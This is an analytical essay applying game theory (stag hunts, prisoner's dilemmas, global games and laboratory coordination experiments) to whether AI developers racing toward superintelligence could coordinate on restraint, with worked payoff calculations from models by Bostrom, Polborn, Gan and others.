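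That point is harder to reach when there are many developers. If five companies are racing, a sixth that stays out may barely lower the risk, and it loses its chance of winning. Gan finds that when one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry is much less safe than if all three were bound to that pace. The two-player table probably overstates how much one company could achieve by stopping.

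### What waiting costs

In the LessWrong model, joint restraint has a payoff of zero. If waiting instead leaves a developer worse off by k, then R = −k and the temptation threshold becomes (W + k)/(W + D). With the same numbers and k = 0.5, the temptation threshold rises from 10% to 15%, and the joint-race threshold from 2.7% to 8.1%. But restraint could be worth more than zero if it only postpones AI and makes it safer. If the prospect of sharing in a safer system later is worth 0.5 today, the temptation threshold falls to 5%. The thresholds therefore depend heavily on whether "joint restraint" means a permanent ban or a delay.

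Customers may lose only a modest amount from a delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan considers a lab that first puts its computing power into safety research, then follows the same development path it would otherwise have started at once. Because computing power keeps growing during the wait, the lab can later develop just as fast with a smaller share of it and use the rest for more safety work. In one version, catastrophe risk falls from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario supposes, the plan with the smallest loss to customers involves 7.5 months of learning and loses them 4.1%. These figures leave out what the lab might lose to a rival, which could be most of a company's loss from waiting.

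The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks waiting could do far more harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure ageing. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without it and would have 1,400 with it. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

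In Bostrom's simplest model, a safe launch adds 1,360 years compared with never building superintelligence, and a catastrophe takes away 40, so the temptation threshold, W/(W + D), is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. The threshold in the LessWrong post is 10% because the post assumes that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, whereas in Bostrom's model winning is 34 times as good as catastrophe is bad. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 20/60, or 33%.

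Bostrom counts only people alive now, and anyone who also cares about future generations would have a much larger D. The 97% figure also treats every extra year as equally valuable, though most people don't. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, even though the flip leaves life expectancy unchanged. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper abhorrent, and at 58 he worries about being killed by AI before he reaches 65.

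The comparison also changes if the choice is between launching now and launching later. People with an average of 40 years left to live face roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in a given year. On Bostrom's assumptions, a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI from 20% to below about 18%. The case for waiting then depends more on how fast safety improves than on how high the risk is. In most of his models, the best delay is between a few months and a few years, and he often recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment. A developer with these values wouldn't want everyone to stop today but might want a joint pause shortly before full deployment.

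### Whose gains and whose AI?

W and D also depend on whose interests the developer considers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. A selfish leader considers the few decades of life she would lose in a catastrophe, but not the people who would have lived after her.

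Economists have a rough measure of D for ordinary people. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a standard value of life at which avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's economic output per head. Scaling that up to certain death puts D at $10 million. Someone who valued a safe AI win at $1 million would then have a temptation threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. Someone who valued winning as much as life would have a threshold of 50%. The scaling is crude, since people may want far more than 100 times as much money to accept certain death as to accept a 1% risk. But it shows how a founder who expects to gain a fortune and a place in history could be attracted to a gamble that most of the company's customers would refuse.

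Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as personal reasons for wanting AGI early. He also argues that people who are old, ill or badly off should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are secure and satisfied. By that reasoning, a rich and healthy chief executive has more to lose than most people, so personal interest doesn't always push a leader toward racing.

A developer may also think that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts the chance of losing control at 5% if it wins and 30% if the rival wins. With W = 1, L = −0.5 and D = 9, T is 0.50, because only its own system is built if it races alone. S is −3.05, and P, halfway between them, is −1.28. This developer puts the overall risk of a race at 17.5% and would prefer joint restraint to a race, but it would still rather race alone than have everyone hold back. If the rival makes the same estimates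 in its own favor, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each puts the average risk far above the 10% threshold.

The temptation threshold applies to the risk a developer assigns to its own system when nobody else is racing, so a leader's general estimate of the chance of doom may be the wrong number to put into the formula. Evidence that the developer's own methods were less reliable than it thought could remove its temptation, but news about the rival would not.

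### When restraint means going slower

L drops out of the temptation threshold only if joint restraint means that nobody builds. If everyone merely goes more slowly, somebody still wins, and the fear of losing comes back. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the first country to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x of finishing first, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country imposes an expected cost c on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

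(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game like the stag hunt if c is larger than the left side. With A = 1, B = 0.2 and x = 0.3, for example, the left side is 0.16. At a 15% chance of catastrophe, a loss only slightly larger than the prize would be enough to remove the temptation. Making defeat worse lowers B, which widens the gap between first and second place and so raises the required cost.

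Money earned before AGI arrives can also raise the threshold. Abraham and colleagues include the returns that countries earn from ordinary AI in a version where AGI might arrive in any round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and a country accelerating alone earns an extra 0.02 per round until then, c has to exceed 0.34 with the other numbers unchanged. That is more than twice the previous threshold. This version probably describes AI companies better than the one with a single prize, because they sell products while they race.

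Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the fullest treatment of a pause after which somebody still wins. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The team fixes the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and asks how bad the catastrophe would have to be for a developer to prefer joint restraint.

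In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so it is slower but perfectly safe if it wins. A state that races is more likely to win but has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state. The "winner's advantage" measures how much worse a safe loss is than a safe win, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (winner takes all). Roussel and colleagues write it as W, but the LessWrong model uses W for something else, so this report calls it V. A safe loss is then worth 1 − V.

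Three more quantities determine who wins. Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. σ is uncertainty about the technology, and the larger it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed counts. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of losing is u = 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)), and the laggard's is 1 minus that. Let s be the probability that a racing winner stays in control, 0.85, and let B = (1 − s)/σ be the boost from racing. A state prefers to pause when its rival pauses if

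C > [V/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × u − 1,

and it prefers to pause even when its rival races if

C > [sV/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × u − 1.

Applying both formulas to the leader and to the laggard gives four thresholds, which divide the possibilities into four worlds. In "Preemption", the only stable outcome is for both to race. "Trust" is the stag hunt. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

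For equal rivals, u is one half. With V = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5. The threshold for pausing is about 1.6 when the rival pauses, from (1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, and about 8.9 when the rival races, from (0.85/0.15) × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1. We calculated the values in the table ourselves from the two formulas.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the rival pauses | C above 1.6 | C above 0.8 |
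| Pauses even if the rival races | C above 8.9 | C above 2.2 |

At the lower uncertainty, equal rivals are in a stag hunt if catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. At the higher uncertainty, the range is 0.8 to 2.2. Greater uncertainty makes racing less useful, because a lone racer wins 68% of the time instead of 82%. Both thresholds fall, but the upper one falls much more, so most of the range that was a stag hunt at the lower uncertainty becomes harmony.

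These numbers look much lower than the LessWrong post's ratio of nine, partly because they are measured from a different zero. When V = 1, zero is the payoff for losing safely, and a joint pause between equals is worth 0.5. Measured from the joint pause, a safe win gains 0.5 and a catastrophe loses C + 0.5. As a ratio of that loss to that gain, the range at σ = 0.1 runs from about 4.2 to 18.7. At a 15% risk, the LessWrong model gives a stag hunt whenever the ratio is above 5.7, with no upper limit. The lower bounds are close, and they still differ because a lone racer in Roussel and colleagues' model isn't certain to win. Their model has an upper limit because a lone pauser can still win, and would win safely, whereas in the LessWrong model it has no chance.

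The stag hunt range also depends on the 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those surveys don't measure the risk to a state that races while its rival pauses. At 5%, with σ = 0.1, the range would be about 2.9 to 5.2 on their scale. They also cite polls, open letters and government summits as signs that the perceived cost of losing control, and so the room for a moratorium, is growing, though they think that room is still limited. But growing alarm may just as well reflect a higher p as a higher C, and it is hard to infer either from a poll.

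In their model, a stag hunt also depends heavily on the rivals being close. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both made the same choice, the range at σ = 0.1 shrinks to between about 2.8 and 4.3. Above 79%, it disappears. A leader with a 95% chance would have a large enough lead to pause whatever the laggard did, but the laggard would race unless C was above about 3.9. Telling the laggard that the leader had paused would not help, because the pause gives the laggard a chance to catch up.

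## Why would developers race if they all prefer joint restraint?

Two developers in a stag hunt may still end up racing, because each does better by racing if it expects the other to race. If both expect a race, both will race, and their expectations will turn out to be right. This can happen even if neither is greedy or blind to the danger, as long as each is unsure enough about whether the other will hold back.

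### How sure is sure enough?

Solving Askell and colleagues' inequality for q, the probability that the rival holds back, shows that restraint is a developer's better choice when

q > (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the *required trust*, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which a developer should hold back. It depends on R − T, which is what a developer loses by racing when its rival holds back, and P − S, which is what it loses by holding back when its rival races. In Skyrms's deer hunt these losses are 1 and 3, so a hunter has to be at least 75% sure that his partner will hunt deer too.

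Stag hunts can differ widely in how much trust restraint requires. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state needs to be only 11% sure that its rival will hold back. The threshold is 33% with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs and 80% in Grace's safety-or-suicide race. Two wary players could easily hold back in the first game and race in the third.

In the two-developer model from the LessWrong post, R − T is pD − (1 − p)W and P − S is (1 − p)(W − L)/2. With W = 1, L = −0.5 and D = 9 as before, required trust falls quickly as the risk rises:

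| Chance of catastrophe | R − T | P − S | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.20 | 0.66 | 77% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| 50% | 4.00 | 0.375 | 9% |

At 10%, where temptation disappears, required trust is 100%. A developer just past that point would prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, but even a slight doubt about its rival would make it race.

The value of losing, L, doesn't affect whether a developer is tempted, but it strongly affects how much trust a developer needs before stopping. At a 20% risk, the required trust is 37.5% if a rival's victory is worth −0.5. It rises to about 62% if that victory is worth −3, perhaps because the loser expects to be dominated permanently, and falls to about 17% if losing is worth 0.5 because the winner would share the benefits. So people who warn about losing to China, or to a careless competitor, are raising a concern that matters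 even in a stag hunt. Their warnings also make restraint harder to reach, since anyone who believes them needs more trust.

The effect of having more rivals depends on whether they decide independently. Suppose there are six developers, all who race are equally likely to win, and the risk is 20% however many race. If the other five decide independently, a developer must be about 81% sure that each will hold back before it is better off doing the same, which amounts to a 34% chance that all five hold back. If the five all make the same choice, a 17% chance is enough, because a developer gains little by joining a race against five others.

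Roussel and colleagues call their version of the stag hunt "Trust" and write that diplomatic trust and signals of intention determine the outcome. Their payoffs imply a similar pattern, in which a state needs less confidence in its rival's restraint as catastrophe gets worse. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with the paper's lower level of technological uncertainty, a state must be 79% sure that its rival will show restraint before restraint is its own better choice, if catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The threshold falls to 48% if catastrophe is three times as bad and 20% if it is five times as bad.

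### The better equilibrium and the safer one

Game theorists compare the equilibria of a stag hunt in two standard ways. An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* if it gives every player more than the other equilibrium does. Joint restraint is always payoff dominant, since R > P. An equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game is *risk dominant* if its action is the best reply to a rival equally likely to choose either action. Joint restraint is risk dominant only when required trust is below 50%.

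With the numbers used above, required trust falls to 50% when the risk reaches about 16%. Between 10% and 16%, the developers are in a stag hunt where joint restraint is better for both, but racing is the safer choice for each. If losing is worth −3, this range is 10% to 25%.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed both ideas in the 1980s, gave priority to payoff dominance, reasoning that players who can all see that one equilibrium is best for everybody should be able to expect each other to play it. That is reasonable if the players are sure of each other's reasoning, but much less so for a company deciding whether to risk its future on a competitor acting sensibly.

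### Two kinds of doubt

A developer may be confident that its rival also wants joint restraint, and doubt only whether the rival will take the chance of stopping. Or it may suspect that the rival would rather race alone, since the rival might put the risk at 5% or trust its own safety methods more than anyone else's. A frank conversation could do a good deal to ease the first doubt. It does less for the second, because a rival tempted to race has every reason to sound as worried as one that wants to stop.

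The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied the second doubt in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his models, a state is either a security seeker, which would rather return cooperation than exploit it, or an expansionist, which would rather exploit it. Neither side can be certain which type the other is. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers to reciprocate, and a security seeker cooperates only if that belief is strong enough. He argues that states that cooperate because they fear punishment are not acting on trust.

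His distinction fits into the formula for required trust. Let t be the chance that a rival developer has a stag hunter's preferences, and h the chance that a rival with those preferences would hold back. A tempted rival always races, so q = t × h. At a 20% risk, q must be at least 37.5%. A developer that is 60% sure its rival has a stag hunter's preferences must therefore be at least 62.5% sure that such a rival would hold back. If it is only 30% sure of the preferences, q is too low even if such a rival would certainly hold back.

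Kydd's states are also uncertain about each other's beliefs, and he uses this model to study how hostility spirals. In a tragic spiral, two security seekers frighten each other into a conflict neither wanted. In a nontragic spiral, at least one side is expansionist and the other is right to be afraid. Both can happen among rational players, but Kydd finds the nontragic kind far more likely. He interprets the origins of the Cold War as a nontragic spiral between an initially trusting United States and a suspicious, possibly expansionist Soviet Union.

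If AI developers resemble the states in Kydd's models, their distrust of one another is some evidence that at least one of them deserves it, which counts against the view that the AI race is just a misunderstanding. The evidence is not strong. Kydd uses history to illustrate his models, not to test them, because almost any course of events fits some set of beliefs and preferences. In most of the models, the players also can't act on what they learn from each other's moves, though in one they can build trust through gestures that require some sacrifice. Still, he gives a reason not to assume that people who race and say they are afraid would all prefer joint restraint.

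### Doubts about doubts

Restraint can fail even when both developers are stag hunters and each is certain that the other is. Suppose developer A knows that B would like to hold back, but sees a 70% chance that B suspects A of being tempted to race. If B does suspect this, it will race in self-defence. A can therefore be at most 30% confident that B will hold back, which is less than the 37.5% it needs at a 20% risk, so A races. Even if B had no such suspicion, it will race too if it can guess A's reasoning, because it will expect A to race.

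In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed how even a very small worry of this kind can spread. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, describes their result for hunters who catch the stag only if everyone takes part. Each hunter's payoff from hunting alone differs from the others' by a small random amount that only he can see. When these differences are small enough, step-by-step reasoning about what the others might do leaves every hunter only one choice, to abandon the stag. Theorists call games of this kind *global games*.

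The reasoning is easier to follow with two developers who each estimate the risk of catastrophe and may be off by a couple of percentage points.

1. A developer whose estimate is 9% is tempted, so it races whatever it expects of its rival.
2. A developer whose estimate is 11% isn't tempted, but it needs to be 87% sure of its rival. The rival's estimate could quite easily be 9%, so it can't be that sure, and it races.
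3. A developer whose estimate is 12% needs to be 77% sure. It has to allow for rivals at 9%, who are tempted, and for rivals at 11%, who race because they are worried about rivals at 9%.

This worry spreads to developers at higher levels of risk until it reaches those who can tolerate it. To find where it stops, suppose that every developer below some cut-off races. A developer exactly at the cut-off thinks its rival is about as likely to be below it as above it, so it can count on restraint with a probability of at most one half. If it needs more than that, it races too, and the cut-off moves up. The cut-off stops rising where required trust is 50%, at a risk of about 16%, which is also where racing stops being risk dominant. A developer at 14% might therefore have to race even if it is quite sure that neither it nor its rival is tempted to.

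Above 16%, the same reasoning doesn't guarantee restraint. Developers with high risk estimates could make those with lower estimates more confident that their rivals will hold back, just as developers with low estimates make those with higher ones worry that their rivals will race. But this requires some level of risk at which a developer would stop even if its rival raced. The two-developer model has no such level short of certain catastrophe, so if everyone expects everyone else to race, the race can persist at a risk of 50% or 90%. If a second racer adds enough danger of its own, that level does exist, and very alarmed developers could then give moderately alarmed ones a reason to hold back.

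Developers may not need different information for this to happen. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari study players who make small errors in judging what their options are worth. In their theory, these errors remove the multiple equilibria, which makes behaviour easier to predict. In their experiments, how often people coordinated depended on public information, as predicted. They attribute about half of the noise in people's strategic choices to these errors.

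The global-games argument applies best to rivals who nearly agree about the risk. If one developer puts the risk at 2% and another at 40%, the argument isn't needed to explain the race, because the first developer is tempted to race and the second has good reason to fear that it will.

### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Economists have run stag hunts with paid volunteers for more than three decades. Because the experimenter sets the payoffs and announces them, everyone knows that joint restraint pays best. In the experiments described here the players could not talk to one another. (Letting them talk often changes the results.)

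The best-known early experiment is that of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an "effort" from 1 to 7. Everyone's payoff depended on their own effort and on the lowest effort in the group, and in dollars it was

0.2 × (lowest effort) − 0.1 × (own effort) + 0.6.

Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest effort, and the group played again.

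Crawford reports that 31% chose 7, the highest effort, in the first round and only 2% chose 1, the lowest. But a single low choice reduced the payoff of everyone who had chosen high, and the groups moved toward the lowest effort over the following rounds. When the experimenters put the same people into pairs, with a new partner each round, effort showed little or no downward trend.

Much of the difference comes from how much trust each player needs to have in the others. If a player is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects everyone else to pick one of those two numbers, 7 is the better choice when the chance that all the others pick 7 is above 50%. That requires being just over 50% sure of a single partner, but about 95% sure of each of 14 others who decide independently. Smaller differences in group size matter too. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more easily than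 groups of six.

The number of people who have to cooperate also matters. In a second set of experiments, groups of nine played for payoffs that depended on the *median* effort instead of the lowest. The median didn't fall in these groups. It stayed at its first-round level, which was usually below the best one. Crawford compares the two designs to a faculty meeting that can't start without a quorum, which is everyone when the lowest effort counts and half the members when the median does. If one racing company is enough to cause a catastrophe, AI developers face the harder case, in which everyone has to cooperate.

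Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) turned to ordinary two-player stag hunts and asked whether required trust is all that counts. They used three versions, each with a required trust of 80%. In each version eight groups of eight people played 75 rounds against randomly chosen members of their group. Take the advantage of joint stag over joint hare (R − P) as one unit:

| Version | Cost of leaving a willing partner (R − T) | Cost of hunting stag alone (P − S) | Chose stag, round 1 | Chose stag, round 8 |
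|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.09 | 0.36 | 75% | 71% |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 55% |
| Steep | 2 | 8 | 53% | 31% |

The percentages come from data that *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled from eight earlier papers. The figures for the mild version also include a later experiment with the same relative payoffs.

Although all three versions required the same trust, people were much more willing to hunt stag when the joint prize was large compared with the loss from guessing wrong. This partly supports Katzke and Futerman's claim about the gap between joint restraint and a joint race. A wider gap doesn't change how much trust is required, but it may make people more willing to extend that trust. In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) designed an experiment to separate the effects of payoff dominance and risk dominance, and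 found that each affects people's choices independently.

The middle version happens to have the same relative payoffs as the two-developer AI model at a risk of about 11.7%. By the eighth round, a little over half of its players were still choosing stag. Groups varied widely under identical rules and payoffs, with 88% choosing stag in one and 13% in another.

### More trust needed, less restraint

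Most of the older experiments used games with a required trust between 67% and 80%, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new one with a wider range. In its main version, 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once, on a single screen, for 15 rounds. They never met the same partner twice. In every game, joint stag paid 90 points and joint hare paid 60, while T and S varied. At the end, one randomly chosen game from one randomly chosen round decided what each student was paid, at $35 per 100 points. Six of the 16 games give a fair idea of the results:

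| T | S | Required trust | Chose stag, first round | Chose stag, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |

More people chose stag in games that required less trust, and the difference grew as players gained experience. Stag hunters were disappointed and gave up in games that required a lot of trust, while most of the doubters switched to stag in games that required little.

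But the 50% threshold doesn't reliably predict what players choose. In the game that required 47% trust, stag was risk dominant, yet only 40% of players were choosing it by the end. In the game that required 80%, half the players still chose stag, perhaps because they lost only 20 points if they were let down. One game with a required trust of 43% ended with more than 90% choosing stag in one session and fewer than 20% in another.

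Many more students also chose stag when Dal Bó and colleagues gave a different group one game to play instead of 16. In a game that required 62%, stag hunters became more common with experience, whereas in the 16-game version they had dwindled to 20%. The researchers suspected that the crowded screen was harder to think about, so they made the single game more complicated by offering five options instead of two. People played it much as they had played the simple one.

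Dislike of risk doesn't seem to explain the failures either. Half of the sessions in the 16-game experiment paid students in lottery tickets, a method meant to cancel out that dislike, and those students behaved almost the same as the others. Uncertainty about other people apparently discouraged students from choosing the stag.

### From students to AI companies

Laboratory experiments are good evidence that people can fail to reach an outcome they would all prefer even when the only obstacle is uncertainty about one another. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to rule out that someone was tempted to defect. Experimenters rule out a monetary temptation by making T smaller than R, though a player who enjoys beating a partner may still be tempted. These experiments can't help decide whether AI companies are in a stag hunt, because the experimenters start by assuming that their players are in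 one.

These percentages don't transfer to AI companies, because nobody knows whether a chief executive facing a 20% risk of extinction would act like a student who stands to lose ten dollars, and because companies make decisions through boards, investors and staff. People also seem to differ in how they handle this sort of uncertainty. *Coordination and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2025) found that people who choose stag in a simple stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. It is unknown whether the founders of AI companies are more trusting than the average undergraduate, or much less.

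In some ways, restraint looks easier for companies than for students. Company leaders can talk to each other, know who their rivals are, and deal with the same few rivals for years. In the pooled experiments that required 80% trust, people chose stag more often when they could expect to meet the same partner again.

Other differences point the opposite way. The students knew one another's payoffs, so they doubted only whether a partner with the same preferences would take the chance. AI developers also have doubts about what their rivals prefer. The students had no history of play, while the companies have been racing for years, and the median-effort groups suggest how strongly a starting point can persist. A student who was let down lost a few dollars and played again a minute later, and this trial and error did much to move the laboratory groups toward one equilibrium or the other. A developer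 that fears a single, irreversible catastrophe can't count on a second round in which to use what it learned.

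## Can developers who fear catastrophe still be tempted to cut safety a little?

Every game so far has given a developer two options, to hold back or to race. In practice, a company can hold back more or less. It can test a new model for eight weeks or for seven, let an AI agent do slightly more on its own, or move a few per cent of its computing power from safety research to capabilities. A developer that puts the risk above the temptation threshold gains nothing by racing at full speed while its rival holds back, but it may still gain by being slightly less careful than the rival. The rival then has a reason to be slightly less careful still. Two developers who both fear a catastrophe could end up much less careful than they were at the start, without either deciding to race.

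This is probably the most serious formal objection to calling the AI race a stag hunt. It goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The danger depends only on how careful the winner is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model as a "race to the bottom on safety", in which a firm that cuts safety is more likely to win, giving its competitors reason to cut theirs. The model also includes "enmity", meaning how much a team minds a rival winning safely, which is close to what L measures in the two-choice model.

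### Danger as a source of strength

Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) gives the version of the argument that is hardest for a proponent of the stag hunt to answer. Two or more players each develop their own variant of a risky technology and choose a number x, with a higher x meaning fewer restrictions. For AI, x measures how much the system is allowed to do independently. If any player's x reaches a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, everyone is destroyed. The overall risk therefore depends only on the least careful player.

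If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and a less restricted system is a stronger competitor. Player i's probability of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of every player's x^α. The number α sets how much strength matters. When α is close to zero, all players have about the same chance, and when it is very large, the strongest player almost always wins. Each player values destruction at −1, losing safely at 0 and winning at π. If π is 0.1, destruction is ten times as bad as winning is good.

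Players can have different values of π. Polborn's example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who heard in 1942 that an atomic bomb might make the ocean explode. He first thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which corresponds to a π of zero. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance of such an explosion was below about three in a million.

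The equilibrium follows in three steps.

1. A player who is more careful than somebody else can relax for free. The risk stays the same, because it depends on the least careful player, and the chance of winning goes up. So in any equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all players are equally careless.
2. For the same reason, nobody gains by tightening up alone. Only a player who goes beyond the shared level can upset it, and the player with the highest π has the most to gain by doing so. That player alone determines which levels can last.
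3. That player compares a slightly better chance of winning with a slightly higher risk. With N players, a shared level below the maximum can last only if

(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x),

where ε(x) is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1%.

The left side measures how attractive a small cut in safety is, and it grows without limit as α rises and the contest becomes more decisive. The right side measures the cut's downside and doesn't depend on α. So however small the prize is compared with destruction, a decisive enough contest leaves maximum recklessness as the only equilibrium. This is because a small cut adds only a little risk, but in a decisive contest it can greatly improve the developer's chance of winning.

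### One percentage point at a time

Polborn works through an example in which risk rises in proportion to x. With two developers who share the same π, the lowest risk that can last is

απ/(4 + 2π + απ).

With π = 0.1, this is 6.7% if α is 3 and 42% if α is 30. The table shows the first case, starting where both developers accept a 1% risk. All payoffs are multiplied by 100 for readability, so winning is worth 10 and destruction −100.

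| Risk both accept | Payoff to each | Payoff to one that adds a point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.95 | 6.71 |
| 2% | 2.90 | 4.48 |
| 3% | 1.85 | 2.75 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 5% | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 6% | −1.30 | −1.29 |
| 7% | −2.35 | −2.49 |

At 1% risk, each developer has an even chance of the prize and an expected payoff of 0.99 × 5 − 1, or 3.95. If one of them goes to 2%, its system becomes twice as strong. With α at 3, it then wins eight times out of nine, and its expected payoff rises to 0.98 × 8.89 − 2, or 6.71. But the other developer has no reason to stay at 1%, and once both are at 2%, each expects only 2.90. Each further cut raises the expected payoff of the developer that makes it, until both reach 6.7%. By then each expects −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get from certain defeat in a safe world.

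If the same two developers, with the same preferences, can choose only a 1% risk or a 50% risk, R is 3.95, T is −45, P is −47.5 and S is −50. This is a stag hunt, and an easy one, because the required trust is only about 5%. A large cut in safety can gain a developer at most the rival's half of the prize, and it adds a great deal of risk. A small cut may gain almost as much while adding far less risk. If α is 30, a developer that goes from 1% to 1.1% while its rival stays at 1% raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 95%.

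A single rival who fears catastrophe less can raise the risk for both developers. Two developers with π = 0.01, for whom destruction is 100 times as bad as winning is good, could settle at a risk of 0.7%. If one of them instead faces a rival with π = 0.1, both end up at a risk of 6.7% or higher.

The developers may end up accepting a risk much higher than 6.7%, because that is only the lowest equilibrium. Every higher level, up to maximum recklessness, is also an equilibrium, since no developer gains by being the only careful one. Above 6.7%, they are in something very like a stag hunt with many levels, similar to the laboratory games in which everyone's pay depended on the lowest effort in the group. If each expects the other to accept a 20% risk, both will. Assurance that the other will be more careful could bring them down to 6.7%, but no lower, because below that point each gains by cutting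 safety first. Polborn cites an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that players in such games will settle on the best equilibrium. The laboratory results support him for pairs, but not for large groups.

### Speed, timing and earnings

In Gan's model, a lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and whether to take one more month. A racing lab takes the extra month only if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083, which is about eight percentage points of risk when the risk is small. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the difference. That figure depends partly on an assumption, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capabilities. The direction of the effect still agrees with Polborn's result, although in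 Gan's model every lab's speed adds to the danger, not just the fastest one's.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk rises. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on the number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms then have enough for both speed and safety.

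Polborn is one of the three economists behind that model, but in his own earlier model, the danger is greatest with two competitors and falls as more are added. With five developers instead of two, the floor in the example above falls from 6.7% to 4.5%, because a small cut is less likely to beat four rivals than one. In Gan's main version, by contrast, labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four. Competition can reduce safety in all of these models, but together they don't show whether fewer companies would be safer.

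Tan models the race as a contest to move first, in which developers choose when to deploy. Each extra month of safety research makes the system more likely to be safe, so deploying early is another way of cutting safety. Let a be the chance that the system is safe at the moment of deployment, V the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying and D the loss in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

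- Leader: aV − (1 − a)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − a)D

Leading is better than following whenever aV > I. D cancels out of this condition, which is Tan's cancellation effect. But deploying has a positive expected value only if aV > I + (1 − a)D. Tan calls the gap between the two conditions the "suicide region", where developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If I = 1, D = 100 and a = 0.9, a developer will deploy to get ahead of a rival once the prize is worth more than 1.1, even though deployment has a negative expected value until the prize is worth 12.2. A worse catastrophe widens this region.

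All this assumes that the rival is about to deploy. If the rival were going to wait as well, a developer that held off for another year would face a lower risk, and D would matter again. Tan accepts this in part, saying that the leader could go back to weighing the danger if reliable monitoring showed that the rival couldn't deploy for a long time. But Tan expects this period to end in a sprint once a lagging developer sees that its rival is close.

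Earnings before AGI give developers a further reason to cut, and how strong it is depends on when they expect AGI. In the many-round model by Abraham and colleagues, a country that has to stick to one pace until AGI arrives will choose the careful one alongside a careful rival only if the expected cost of catastrophe c exceeds

(0.5 − x)(A − B) + [p/(1 − p)] × (F − C),

where p is the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round, and F − C is what a country earns in that round by accelerating alone. With the numbers used earlier (0.16 for the first term and 0.02 for F − C), the required cost varies widely with beliefs about timelines:

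| Chance of AGI in each round | Cost needed to remove temptation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 2% | 1.14 |

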